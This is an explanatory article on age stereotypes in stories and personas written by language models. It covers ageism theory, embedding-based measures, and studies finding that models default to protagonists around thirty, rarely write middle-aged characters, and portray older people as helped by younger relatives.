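# Older characters in stories and personas written by language models

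## Invented characters and the main ideas about ageism

A user who asks a language model to "write a story about saving money" specifies only the topic. The model, a program that writes by computing which words are likely to come next, has to invent a character with a name, an age, a home and a reason to worry about money. It also has to invent a problem and someone who solves it. One story might follow a 26-year-old who spends her first salary too fast and teaches herself to budget. Another might follow a 74-year-old widower whose pension runs short until his granddaughter sets up a savings app for him. Both stories fit the request, though the user asked for neither in particular.

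Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) open *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, a preprint on age in generated stories, with the example of the saving-money request. They note that people already use language models to write fiction, teaching material and children's bedtime stories. A single story about a 26-year-old isn't evidence of ageism, since plenty of good stories have young heroes. But when thousands of people send similar requests and most get back the same sort of person, the stories together form a picture of who leads an ordinary life and what old age consists of. People who absorb that picture may later apply it to themselves.

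Saying that a model "chooses" an age is shorthand. Hong and Choi (2025) explain in *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model* that a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words based on huge amounts of existing text. The output can therefore carry the beliefs of the people who wrote that text, and a character can be 26 even if nobody at the company that built the model wanted that.

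Researchers study who appears in these stories and how the stories portray those characters. To find out who appears, they use an age-unspecified prompt, which names a topic but no age, and record the age of the protagonist (the character the story follows most closely). To compare portrayals, they add "an older adult" or "a younger adult" to the same request, which makes it an older-adult prompt or a younger-adult prompt. Here, older adults are people aged about 60 or more, and midlife runs from 40 to 59, though some studies set other limits.

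A model might write a funny, capable seventy-year-old whenever a user asks for one, but otherwise never mention anybody over 35. Sojib and colleagues point out that a test built only on older-adult prompts would miss this, because those prompts already put an older person in the story. A model could also include plenty of old people in its stories but make all of them lonely.

The same choices arise in writing a persona, a short profile of an invented person that usually includes a name, an age, a job and a few habits or aims. Product designers write personas to represent the people they expect to use a product. A team working on a banking app might imagine a nervous retired teacher of 68 and a busy courier of 29, and check whether both could manage each new screen. Some survey researchers give a model a persona and have it answer a questionnaire as that person might, either to test the questions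 or to stand in for human respondents. People who build simulations use personas to fill a virtual town or market.

A persona has no plot, so the question of who solves the problem mostly doesn't apply. Its age is usually given as a number, which makes it easier to count than the age of a character described only as "retired". Personas also have a practical use. If a model writes a design team's personas and leaves out everyone over 60, the team may unknowingly build for customers in their thirties.

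### Ageism, hostile and benevolent

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Ageing* (2025), defines ageism as stereotypes (how people think), prejudice (how they feel) and discrimination (how they act) based on age. Believing that a man of 70 can't learn new software is a stereotype. Feeling irritated at having to work with him is prejudice, and refusing to train him is discrimination. People can be ageist towards any age group, and towards themselves. WHO's examples include workplace practices that keep younger people out of decisions. Ng (2021), in *Societal Age Stereotypes in the U.S. and U.K. from a Media Database*, credits the concept to Butler, whose original version covered institutional policies as well as attitudes and behaviour. Researchers studying generated text mostly look for stereotypes, because generating a story doesn't deprive a real person of a job.

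Hostile ageism involves resentment, contempt or exclusion. For example, a manager might tell a 62-year-old that it is time to go and let somebody younger have the post. Benevolent ageism involves kindness or protection that assumes older people are less able, as when a well-meaning bank clerk explains a 75-year-old customer's account to her daughter instead of to her.

Psychologists measure hostile and benevolent ageism with the Ambivalent Ageism Scale, a questionnaire of 13 statements that people rate from strongly disagree to strongly agree. *Ageism and Behavior Change During a Health Pandemic*, a study that used the scale, gives examples of both. One of the four hostile statements is "Old people are a drain on the healthcare system and economy", and one of the nine benevolent statements is that people should always offer older people help, even when they have not asked for it. In *Expanding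 Benevolent Ageism*, Sublett and Bisconti (2019) gave the scale, with ten extra items, to people aged 65 and over and asked about their own experiences. Benevolent ageism split into unwanted help, protection or assistance with thinking, and condescending endearment, such as a stranger calling a grown woman "sweetie".

Help is ageist when age alone, without any sign of need, is the reason for it, or when the helper takes over the decision. A granddaughter who fixes her grandfather's phone because he asked her to is not being ageist, and Sojib and colleagues accept that receiving help need not mean having less control over one's life. The difference is often hard to tell in a 500-word story. Participants in *Ageism against Older Adults* also judged benevolent ageist acts more acceptable than hostile ones. Checking a story for insults will not catch a scene where a kindly son makes all the choices.

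### Warm but not competent

*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, by Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002), offers an account of prejudice as more than dislike, which helps make sense of benevolent ageism. In their stereotype content model, people who meet a stranger want to know whether the stranger has good intentions (warmth) and can carry them out (competence). People judge whole groups on the same two dimensions, and a group can score high on one and low on the other. Each combination tends to evoke a different emotion.

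| Warmth | Competence | Emotion | Example from American stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Admiration | The middle class |
| High | Low | Pity | Older people |
| Low | High | Envy | Rich people |
| Low | Low | Contempt | Welfare recipients |

The model also predicts how warm and competent people will think a group is. People see high-status groups as competent because they assume, on shaky grounds, that status comes from ability. They see a group as cold if it seems to compete with the rest of society for money, jobs or education, and as warm if it doesn't. According to the model, older people seem to have low status and not to compete for these resources, so people see them as "warm but not competent".

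*This Old Stereotype* (Cuddy, Norton and Fiske, 2005) reports the ratings behind that placement. American respondents rated 24 social groups on five-point scales. "Elderly people" scored 3.78 for warmth, against an average of 3.18 across the groups, and 2.63 for competence, against an average of 3.10. They also scored lower than most other groups on status and competitiveness, as the model predicts. Students in six other countries, including Japan and South Korea, also rated elderly people higher on warmth than on competence, which is evidence that the stereotype is not held only by Westerners.

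Cuddy and colleagues draw on an older argument about modernization to explain why old age carries low status. The argument is that longer lives led industrial societies to institutionalize retirement, which took older people out of prestigious posts. New technology made their experience less valuable, younger relatives moved away, and once most people could read, they no longer needed elders to remember things for them. This explains why the stereotype might recur across countries, but it is a historical account that the ratings alone don't test.

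According to Fiske and colleagues, the friendly half of the stereotype makes it easier to leave a group in a subordinate place, because everyone can still feel fond of the group. Cuddy and colleagues tested a similar idea on 55 students, using an invented character called George, a retired plumber of 71. Students who read that George's memory had begun to fail rated him as *warmer* than did students who read that he had found his lost keys unaided, or who read nothing about his memory. The sample was small and came from one university, but the result suggests how the two halves of the stereotype might be linked, since an old man who seems competent may lose some of the affection that a helpless one receives.

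*Diversity in Old Age* (Vauclair, Esteves and colleagues, 2024) seriously challenges the view that "warm but not competent" is the stereotype of old age. Participants in the United States, Germany, Japan, Lebanon and Portugal rated 19 kinds of older person instead of older people in general. The mixed pattern did not clearly appear, and each kind tended to be rated low, middling or high on both warmth and competence. Vauclair and colleagues suspect that the general label brings to mind one typical figure, perhaps a very old and inactive one, and that nobody knows exactly whom respondents have in mind. The words "an older adult" in a prompt are just as vague. The warmth and competence model is therefore useful for sorting portrayals, but a generated character who doesn't fit the "warm but not competent" type may still be a stereotype of another sort.

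### The wise elder and the perfect grandparent

Some of those other types are flattering. Vauclair and colleagues trace research on types of older people back to the 1970s and 1980s. In a 1986 study, Schmidt and Boland had students list the traits of a typical old person and sort them into groups. Eight of the resulting types were negative, including the recluse and the curmudgeon, and four were positive, including the sage and the perfect grandparent. Later work added the "golden ager", the active and contented retiree of holiday advertisements.

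Czopp, Kay and Cheryan, in *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful*, define positive stereotypes as favourable beliefs about social groups. Researchers count these beliefs as stereotypes because they work in the same way as unfavourable ones. Ng describes age stereotypes as generalizations that ignore individual differences, and "old people are wise" fits that description as well as "old people are cranky" does. Assuming that people have a good quality because of their age is called positive ageism, a term that Sojib and colleagues take from the sociologist Erdman Palmore.

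A flattering stereotype may also have a drawback. *A Social Psychological Perspective on the Stigmatization of Older Adults* gives the example of the "perfect grandmother", whom people find warm and likable but also less mentally competent. The sage is harder to fit into this argument, since wisdom is surely a kind of competence. The likelier problem with the sage is that she is a narrow character, because someone who exists to advise the young doesn't need a career, a love affair or mistakes of her own.

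A wise grandmother in fiction is not always a sign of prejudice, since a writer may have good reasons for including her. Sojib and colleagues make a similar point about positive portrayals in general. It takes many stories to show whether a model writes many other kinds of older characters.

### How researchers compare hundreds of texts

Reading hundreds of stories closely takes a long time, so researchers also use two kinds of automatic measurement.

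An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A trained model produces this list, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model Hong and Choi used produces 1,024 numbers for each sentence. Usually no single number stands for "age" or "money"; the numbers represent the meaning together, and one can picture the whole list as an arrow pointing in some direction.

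Cosine similarity is a score for how closely two of these arrows point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. If each story had only two numbers, an age-unspecified story might have the embedding (3, 4), a younger-adult story (4, 3) and an older-adult story (5, 0). All three arrows have length 5, so the bottom line is 25 for each pair. For the age-unspecified and younger-adult stories, the top line is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and 24 / 25 = 0.96. For the age-unspecified and older-adult stories, it is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15, and 15 / 25 = 0.60. The age-unspecified story is therefore closer to the younger-adult one. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

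The score does not show why two stories are similar. They may score as similar because both take place in an office, even if the characters' ages play no direct part. Researchers can make embeddings more specific by tying them to a theory, as Hong and Choi did with the stereotype content model. They wrote sentences such as "These people are always friendly" and "These people are always capable", and used their embeddings to fit a formula that scores any new sentence for warmth and competence.

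An LLM coder is a large language model that labels texts by answering a fixed set of questions about them. Sojib and colleagues used one to record each protagonist's age, who resolved the central problem, and whether someone younger, older or about the same age gave substantial help. They did not give the coder the name of the model that wrote each story or the prompt that produced it.

An LLM coder can apply the same instructions to hundreds of stories. It is less reliable when a story gives no age, because it must then estimate one from cues such as retirement, career stage or family. A coder with its own stereotypes might label a character who dislikes smartphones as 70 when the story would fit a 45-year-old equally well. The usual check is to have people label some of the same stories independently and measure how often they agree with the coder. Sojib and colleagues leave this check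 to future work.

### Why age came later than gender and race

Sojib and colleagues write that age has received far less attention than gender or race in research on AI fairness, and Hong and Choi describe the same imbalance in work on stereotypes in language models. Neither paper really tries to explain it. One likely reason is that many early tests scored text for sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is) or for toxicity, and a stereotype that calls older people sweet and helpless will often pass both. That can't be the whole reason, because stereotypes of women are often kindly worded too, and researchers studied those early. Another reason may be that fewer people are in a position to raise the problem, since earlier critics cited by Sojib and colleagues found older people missing from AI development and policy.

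Researchers studied how language software handles age before they studied age in full stories. Sojib and colleagues cite a 2018 paper on how sentiment software treats age-related words and a 2022 set of test questions that covers age among other traits. Their own study of age in stories came out in 2026, five years after a study of gender in stories by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

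## How old the main character is when the prompt gives no age

Before anyone tried it with age, researchers had left race and gender out of prompts to see what models would fill in. In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues asked five models for 100-word stories about Americans at school, at work and in love. Judging by their names, 71% to 84% of the characters were white, depending on the model and the setting, and other racial groups typically made up a smaller share of the characters than of the American population. When the prompt paired a star student with a struggling one, "Maria" was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star 364 times.

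Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the opening of a story about a talking animal that didn't state the animal's gender. The models made the animal male in 40.6% of 23,800 stories and female in 2.2%. In the rest, they wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. People who completed almost the same opening made the animal female 13.4% of the time.

Sojib and colleagues applied the method to age in November 2026. Because age is a number, they could measure how young the typical protagonist was as well as count how many were old.

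### Twenty-two topics, three prompts, three models

The study covers 22 everyday topics in five areas of life.

| Area | Topics |
|---|---|
| Economic life | Employment, personal finances, income stability, rising prices, future savings, debt repayment |
| Careers | Professional development, new skills, career growth |
| Social life | Community events, social belonging, professional networking, making friends, social status |
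| Civic life | Civic duty, current politics |
| Technology | New technology, transportation, online banking, automated systems, online privacy, social media |

For each topic, Sojib and colleagues wrote three prompts that differ only in their last words. For online banking, the older-adult prompt was "Generate a 500 word story about online banking for an older adult." The younger-adult prompt ended in "a younger adult", and the age-unspecified prompt ended in "a person".

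Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B each received every prompt three times. A model rarely writes the same story twice, so the repeats give some idea of how much its answers vary. This produced 594 stories (22 topics × 3 prompts × 3 models × 3 runs), with a median length of 543 words. Of these, 198 were responses to the prompts that gave no age, 66 from each model.

Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that the wording is ambiguous. A story "for an older adult" could be one for an older person to read, whatever the protagonist's age. The protagonists' median age in these stories was 72, so the models either treated the phrase as describing the character or gave older readers a protagonist their own age. The ambiguity matters less for the prompt that gives no age, since "for a person" hardly narrows the audience.

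### Measuring how young a story is

Suppose GPT-5 writes a story about debt repayment for "a person". To find out which age group the story resembles, Sojib and colleagues compared it with GPT-5's own debt stories for younger and older adults. They turned each story into an embedding and scaled all the embeddings to the same length, so that none counted for more than another. They then averaged the three younger-adult stories into one embedding and the three older-adult stories into another. The "lean" of the age-unspecified story is the difference between two cosine similarities:

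lean = cos(n, y) − cos(n, o)

Here n is the embedding of the age-unspecified story, and y and o are the average embeddings of the younger-adult and older-adult stories. If the story scores 0.91 against y and 0.87 against o, its lean is +0.04. A positive lean means the story is closer to the younger-adult stories than to the older-adult ones, and a negative lean means the opposite.

All seven stories in this comparison come from the same model and deal with the same topic, so a shared subject or a habit of style can't produce a lean by itself. Leans are also small because any two GPT-5 stories about debt have a lot in common.

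The lean takes in everything about a story at once, including the setting, the job, the family and the tone. The ages themselves come from the LLM coder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Sojib and colleagues used them to calculate a "default position", which shows how far the age-unspecified protagonist stands along the line from the younger-adult protagonist to the older-adult one:

default position = (unspecified age − younger age) / (older age − younger age)

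A value of 0 means that the age-unspecified protagonist is as old as the younger-adult one, and a value of 1 means that he or she is as old as the older-adult one. Across all the stories, the median protagonist was 23 for the younger-adult prompts, 30 for the age-unspecified prompts and 72 for the older-adult prompts. Those figures give

(30 − 23) / (72 − 23) = 7 / 49 ≈ 0.14

so the age-unspecified protagonist stands 14% of the way from young to old.

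Sojib and colleagues report 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 28%. This differs from the 14% figure because the calculations were done in a different order. The 14% comes from taking the median of all the ages and then dividing once. Sojib and colleagues divided separately for each model and topic, using the median of the three ages in each group, then averaged the results over the three models and then over the 22 topics. A few extreme values change an average much more than a median. For example, if nine combinations of model and topic had a default position of 0.14 and a tenth had one of 1, the average would be 0.23.

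Something like this probably happened, because one model sometimes wrote about people in their seventies unprompted. The models' typical ages can't explain the gap, since the same single division gives 17% for Gemini, 14% for GPT-5 and 15% for Llama. The 14% figure therefore describes the typical story better, while 23% takes more account of the unusual topics.

### Mostly people of about thirty

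Half of the protagonists whose prompts gave no age were between 27 and 34. When Sojib and colleagues averaged the three models, 21 of the 22 topics leaned positive, with a mean of +0.043. They ranked the topic averages by size in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and the positive and negative ones did not balance (p < .001). The test treats each topic as one observation, which is sensible because three answers to the same prompt are hardly independent.

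Social media, career growth and personal finances leaned most strongly towards younger adults. Online banking and rising prices leaned slightly the same way, and only current politics leaned towards older adults.

The coded ages show a similar pattern, though the two measures don't always agree. The protagonist's median age ranged from 26, in stories about career growth, employment and future savings, to 38, in stories about new technology. The default position was below the halfway mark in every topic, including current politics. A story about politics can apparently resemble the older-adult stories even when its protagonist is fairly young, perhaps because both feature the same public meetings and arguments about the past. Each topic has only nine age-unspecified stories, so the exact order of the topics means little.

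An age below the halfway mark is also weak evidence that a protagonist is young. The midpoint between 23 and 72 is 47.5, so a model that made every protagonist 45 would fall below it too. The raw ages are better evidence, but whether 30 counts as young depends on the scale. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection of generated stories, puts ages 30 to 44 in a band called "adult", above "young adult". It is safer to say that the models usually wrote about people in their late twenties or early thirties than to call those people young.

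The three models differ in how firmly they kept to this.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lean (95% confidence interval) | +0.029 (0.004 to 0.054) | +0.042 (0.029 to 0.055) | +0.060 (0.045 to 0.076) |
| Topics leaning younger, of 22 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Wilcoxon p for the lean | .03 | < .001 | < .001 |
| Median age, younger-adult prompt | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| Median age, age-unspecified prompt | 32.5 | 29 | 29.5 |
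| Median age, older-adult prompt | 74 | 72 | 72 |
| Protagonists aged 40 to 59, all prompts | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Age-unspecified protagonists aged 60 or over, of 66 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini showed the smallest lean, and the lower end of its confidence interval is close to zero. When the prompt gave no age, 15 of Gemini's 66 stories (23%) had a protagonist aged 60 or over, compared with none of the 132 by GPT-5 and Llama. The pooled rate of about 8% (15 of 198) describes none of the three models. These rates may not hold for other topics.

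Most of Gemini's 15 older main characters appear in stories about civic life and technology, so its figure may not be a sign of greater fairness. Gemini may be relying on a stereotype, bringing in an older person when a story needs somebody who is baffled by a new device. The characters might equally be running a campaign or repairing the device. Sojib and colleagues left stories whose prompts gave no age out of their close reading, so their results don't show which is the case. They suggest that later researchers read these stories too.

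### Hardly anyone between 40 and 59

When the prompt gave no age, only about 12 of 198 protagonists (6%) were in midlife. Midlife covers 20 of the 60 years from age 20 to age 79, so a model that picked ages evenly across that range would put a third of its protagonists there. Of the 198 protagonists, 15 were older than midlife and about 170 (86%) were under 40.

Middle-aged protagonists were also rare when the prompt named an age group. None of the younger-adult protagonists were in midlife, and all but two were under 30. Only 2% of the older-adult protagonists were in midlife, and most were at least 70.

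The wording of the age-specified prompts may partly explain their results. Sojib and colleagues note that contrasting "younger" with "older" may have pushed the models towards the two ends of adult life, and a person of 50 isn't clearly either. The contrast can't explain the 6%, though, because the age-unspecified prompt doesn't contain it and leaves the model free to choose 50.

The protagonists' ages cluster within a few years of 30, and a 48-year-old is about as unlikely to appear as a 68-year-old. Sojib and colleagues say that the models treat younger adulthood as the norm. This fits the figures better than a simple bias against older people, which could have produced protagonists anywhere from 20 to 60.

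### How far the age estimates can be trusted

Only 24% of the stories whose prompts gave no age state the protagonist's age, compared with 66% of the younger-adult stories and 74% of the older-adult ones. In the other 76%, the coder had to estimate the age. Its instructions were to quote up to three phrases that informed the estimate, say how confident it was, and always give a single number.

The median of 30 is fairly robust. It stayed at 30 when Sojib and colleagues included only the roughly 48 stories that state an age, and when they included only the estimates that the coder had marked as highly confident. The coder didn't need to guess when a story stated the age, so its own assumptions about age can't have produced the median in those stories. Models could state ages more often for characters of 30 than for others, but that seems unlikely.

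The shortage of middle-aged characters is less certain. An office worker with a mortgage and two children at school could be 34 or 48, but a coder that has to give one number may well put 36 for every character like her. Twenty such characters, who could be any age from 30 to 50, would then all be recorded as being in their mid-thirties, making middle-aged characters seem rarer than they are. Sojib and colleagues don't report the share of middle-aged characters in stories that state an age, which would help settle this.

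A character whose age the story never gives doesn't really have one, and each reader infers an age from the clues. Better coding wouldn't fix this. Finkley and colleagues had a similar problem with the gender of animal characters, and they counted the stories that left it open as a separate group. They could then report both how often the models' stories left gender open and which genders appeared in the rest. Doing the same for age would put about three-quarters of the stories whose prompts gave no age in an "age not stated" group. The comparison isn't exact, because a story can strongly suggest that a man is retired without giving his age, whereas the words "the pig" don't indicate gender at all.

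Finkley and colleagues also labelled 200 of their stories by hand to check the software that matched pronouns to characters. The software scored 0.95 on a measure that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels, where 1 is perfect. Sojib and colleagues have not yet checked their coder this way, although ages are much harder to judge than pronouns. Le Jeune and colleagues used three models together to extract each protagonist's traits, which partly guards against the quirks of a single model, but not against a bias that all three share.

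The lean doesn't depend on the coder, but bias in the embedding model could affect it. Sojib and colleagues used an embedding model from Google's Gemini family, which also includes one of the three models that wrote the stories, and they accept that shared biases may have affected the scores. A general preference for Gemini's prose would matter little, because the lean always compares a model's stories with other stories by the same model. It would be more serious if the embedding model had learned to place ordinary life close to youth, because every age-unspecified story would then score as younger than a human reader would find it. Repeating the comparison with another company's embedding model would be an easy way to check.

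Llama's figure also needs some caution because about 30 of its stories contain long, repetitive passages, and their effect on an embedding is hard to judge. Of the three models, Llama leans most towards younger adults. The other two also lean that way, but the average would be lower without Llama.

Still, the embedding model and the coder come from different companies and work in quite different ways, and the results from both lean towards younger protagonists. Both would have to be separately wrong in the same direction to produce that result by accident. The finding that language models usually write about people well under 40 is therefore more reliable than any exact percentage.

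### Other topics and newer models

Sojib and colleagues drew partly on research into social exclusion in later life to choose their 22 topics, and looked for situations in which a model might repeat assumptions about what older people can do. This is a sensible way to find stereotypes but a poor way to estimate how often stories in general have young heroes, because nobody knows how closely the topics match the requests people really send. The p-values don't solve this problem, since they apply only to the topics on the list.

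Employment, professional development, career growth and professional networking also give a model a reason to choose someone of working age. The list of topics has nothing on illness, bereavement or grandchildren, which might well have brought in older protagonists. But people of 50 look for jobs and promotions too, so the subject of work doesn't explain a median age of 26. It also doesn't explain the results for transportation, rising prices or community events, which concern adults of every age but still have protagonists with median ages no higher than 38.

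Real requests usually contain more detail than "a person", and that detail can change the character's age. Le Jeune and colleagues collected about 650,000 stories of around 200 words, written by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the protagonist, such as a low income or a religion, and usually left age to the model. They then looked for pairs of traits where one was at least twice as common in stories with the other as in the stories overall. In 22 of the 23 models, politically conservative protagonists were disproportionately likely to be 65 or over. In 14 models, protagonists with only a basic education were disproportionately likely to be between 45 and 64. Both links appeared in all ten languages when the researchers analysed each language separately.

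Models do write about people in midlife and old age without being asked to, when another trait in the prompt is linked to age. A panel of 247 people in Britain judged both links to be harmful stereotypes. The links are evidence that the choice of age depends on the rest of the prompt, but they don't show how many protagonists were old overall. If only 5% of all the stories had a protagonist of 65 or over, a group with twice that share would still have only 10%. The links therefore neither confirm nor contradict the median of 30.

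No other team appears to have repeated the study by Sojib and colleagues. *Neutral Is Not Unbiased* (Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni, 2025) may have the closest design. It began with 100 neutral narrative tasks, then added gender and age cues to see how five models' responses changed. Because the researchers supplied the ages, this is closer to comparing older-adult and younger-adult prompts than to observing which age a model picks. The study by Sojib and colleagues is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. It used one English wording for each prompt and ran each three times, whereas Finkley and colleagues ran each of their combinations 50 times. A replication with more runs, several wordings and human coders for the ages would be inexpensive, and it would be most useful for checking the midlife result.

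GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and by May 2026 Le Jeune and colleagues were already testing the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A newer model won't necessarily spread its characters' ages more evenly. In the animal stories, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made the main character male 65.2% of the time and female 1.8%, compared with 40.2% and 2.8% for the older GPT-4o. Models that one company offers at the same time can also differ considerably. Le Jeune and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 made 60% of its protagonists women, while GPT-5 Mini made 60% of its protagonists men. Age may vary as much between models, in which case a median of 30 describes only the three models tested and would have to be measured again for each new one.

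## What happens to main characters when the prompt makes them old

Sojib and colleagues collected the other 396 stories using prompts that named an age group, half with "a younger adult" and half with "an older adult". The typical older protagonist is 72. Gemini named the protagonist Arthur in 64 of its 66 older-adult stories.

For each of the 396 stories, Sojib and colleagues had an LLM record who solved the central problem and who helped. They also read a smaller number themselves to see how the stories portray loneliness, work, machines and family.

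### How the close reading worked

The researchers used thematic analysis, in which a reader labels passages with short codes, such as "widowed" or "grandson explains phone", and then groups the codes into broader themes. All five authors first independently coded the 18 stories about automated systems, which covered three models, two age groups and three runs. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a shared list of codes. Some codes came from the stories and others from earlier research on age stereotypes.

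The three runs of each prompt had turned out much alike. Sojib and colleagues divided the other 21 topics among themselves and, for each topic, read only one story per model and age group, usually the first. That added 126 stories, for a total of about 144. They describe these as 132 sets, one for each combination of topic, model and age group.

Readers can tell which stories are about old people, and those looking for a list of stereotypes will probably find some. One safeguard is to measure how well independent readers agree. Dewan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs*, a study of short answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Four researchers coded 20 answers at a time and discussed their disagreements. After six rounds, their agreement reached 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sojib and colleagues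 report no such figure. Their reading is good evidence that certain patterns exist and of how they work in the stories, but when they write "often" or "sometimes", they usually give no count.

### Loss, experience and machines

Sojib and colleagues repeatedly found older protagonists who have lost a spouse, whose children have moved away, and who go out to meet people as a way of rebuilding a social life that used to be fuller. In one of Gemini's stories about community events, a widower lives in a house that is "less like a home and more like a vast, quiet museum". Young protagonists are lonely too, but for different reasons. One of GPT-5's has moved to a new place and misses "hallway hellos, lab partners", and one of Llama's is shy.

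Some of the nostalgia may just be how language models write. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, from a prompt that gave a nationality but no age. The great majority followed one plot, in which the main character lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition or organising a festival. Of the 50 American stories, 23 had titles beginning "The Last Train". The heroines of the Norwegian stories are mostly local girls, often just back from the city, and a grandmother's tale sometimes prompts them to act.

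A model can evidently write nostalgic stories even when the protagonist isn't old. Nostalgia in stories about older adults is therefore weak evidence that the character's age matters, unless stories about younger adults have less of it. Sojib and colleagues think they do, because the younger protagonists mostly see their families in the present and make new friends. But they judged this by reading the stories, and gpt-4o-mini wasn't one of their three models.

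The older characters are often good at things, usually because of what they already know. In one of Gemini's stories about career growth, an automated logistics system fails and Arthur uses his practical knowledge to suggest another way: "The sensors are down, but the roads aren't." In a Gemini story about a younger adult, the protagonist also does well, but by learning something new. He or she finds some online tutorials and explores automation out of "a spark of curiosity". This is the cleanest comparison that Sojib and colleagues quote, because both stories come from the same model and share a topic and a trade.

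This picture is milder than the one in GPT-3.5's short answers. Dewan and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions from a standard bias test about which of two people, one older and one younger, fits a description. In 824 of these questions, the context gave no grounds for choosing either person. GPT-3.5's answers to 411 of them contained a stereotype or assumption about age, and 73 answers assumed that the older person disliked or resisted change.

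Sojib and colleagues found that older protagonists were not necessarily resistant to change. In one of GPT-5's career stories, Mariela has managed drivers, storms and shortages for years and now needs certificates that match her skills. The task may partly explain why stories differ from answers to direct questions. A question such as "Who is resistant to change?" nearly states the stereotype, whereas a story usually needs a protagonist who makes progress.

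In the older-adult stories, technology is often a way to stay independent. A granddaughter in a GPT-5 story recommends a new device because it can enlarge things, read labels aloud and "remind you about your pills". Younger characters more often use machines to get ahead. One Gemini character can manage spreadsheets "in his sleep", and another teaches himself to program in Python during his lunch breaks and automates part of his job. Some older characters are nervous about technology before anything has gone wrong, like the man in an online-banking story whose finger hovers over the screen.

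Older characters too rarely seem to want a device for editing films, starting a business, or anything else besides large text and pill reminders. Those features are useful, and it would be odd if no story about old age mentioned them.

The struggling older user is also the pattern with the most support from other research. Dewan and colleagues found much the same character using a different model and different tasks. Stereotypes about skill with technology appeared in 175 of GPT-3.5's answers. Of these, 105 portrayed the older person negatively, and none portrayed the younger person that way. In 37 answers GPT-3.5 made up extra details. For example, one question asked which of two interviewees, a pensioner or a high-school student, was up to date, but didn't say how the interview had gone. GPT-3.5 answered that the pensioner had felt overwhelmed and relied on grandchildren.

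### Who helps

By the LLM coder's count, a younger character gives the protagonist substantial help in about 55% of the older-adult stories, and a character of similar age does so in 8%. In the younger-adult stories, an older character helps in 30%. These percentages exclude stories where the helper's age was unclear.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
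| Older protagonist, younger helper | 41% | 76% | 50% | 55% |
| Older protagonist, helper of similar age | 8% | 0% | 17% | 8% |
| Younger protagonist, older helper | 25% | 48% | 19% | 30% |
| Younger protagonist, helper of similar age | 31% | 32% | 26% | about 30% |

The last figure in the table averages the three models' results, because Sojib and colleagues don't give a figure for all the stories together. Adding the rows for each age group shows that younger protagonists get help in about 60% of their stories and older ones in about 63%, which is hardly a difference. Older protagonists get help slightly less often than younger ones in Gemini's stories (49% against 56%) and in GPT-5's (76% against 80%). In Llama's stories, they get help clearly more often (67% against 45%).

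Age mainly changes who helps the protagonist. Young protagonists get help about equally from older people and from people their own age, while old protagonists get it almost entirely from young people.

In GPT-5's stories, the coder found no friends, neighbours or spouses of about the 72-year-old's own age giving substantial help. This is more telling than the number of younger helpers, because most adults whom a 72-year-old meets are younger than she is, but people of 72 also know others of about their own age. The theme of loss may partly explain the absence, since if a story begins after the husband has died and the friends have moved away, a grandchild may be the only person left to call.

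The 30% for younger protagonists includes older characters who are mentors. One of GPT-5's mentors describes professional development as "a map you redraw", which leaves the decisions to the young person. The models can evidently write older characters who share what they know, but they seem more likely to do so when the main character is younger, because older main characters more often need help themselves.

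The coder recorded only whether the helper was older than the protagonist, so the 30% could include a colleague of 35 helping a protagonist of 23, as well as wise elders. The 55% likewise includes both a grandson of 15 and a bank clerk of 58. Sojib and colleagues write that younger relatives in particular do the helping, but this comes from their reading, since the coder's form had no question about family ties.

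### Who solves the problem

The coder also recorded who resolved each story's central problem: the protagonist, mainly another person or institution, or both equally. The table shows how often the protagonist did.

| Protagonist solves the problem | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger-adult prompt | 58% | 48% | 64% | 57% |
| Age-unspecified prompt | 68% | 59% | 76% | 68% |
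| Older-adult prompt | 58% | 47% | 33% | 46% |

Older protagonists aren't necessarily passive in the other 54% of their stories, which include the ones where they and a helper solve the problem together.

Sojib and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the 11-point gap between younger and older protagonists. The test shuffles the labels "younger" and "older" many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. The gap was not statistically significant.

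Nearly all of the overall difference between older and younger protagonists comes from Llama, whose older protagonists solve the problem in 33% of stories and younger ones in 64%. The gap is one point in GPT-5's stories and zero in Gemini's. The overall difference is not significant, but reporting only that would hide the gap in Llama's stories, and a general claim that older protagonists solve fewer problems would misrepresent the other two models' stories.

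Llama 3.1 is the oldest of the three models, so newer ones may have improved, but with only one model from each company, the effect of release date can't be separated from the effect of the company. Llama's long, repetitive stories may also have distorted its figures, because the coder received only the first 12,000 characters of each story and would have missed the ending of any longer one.

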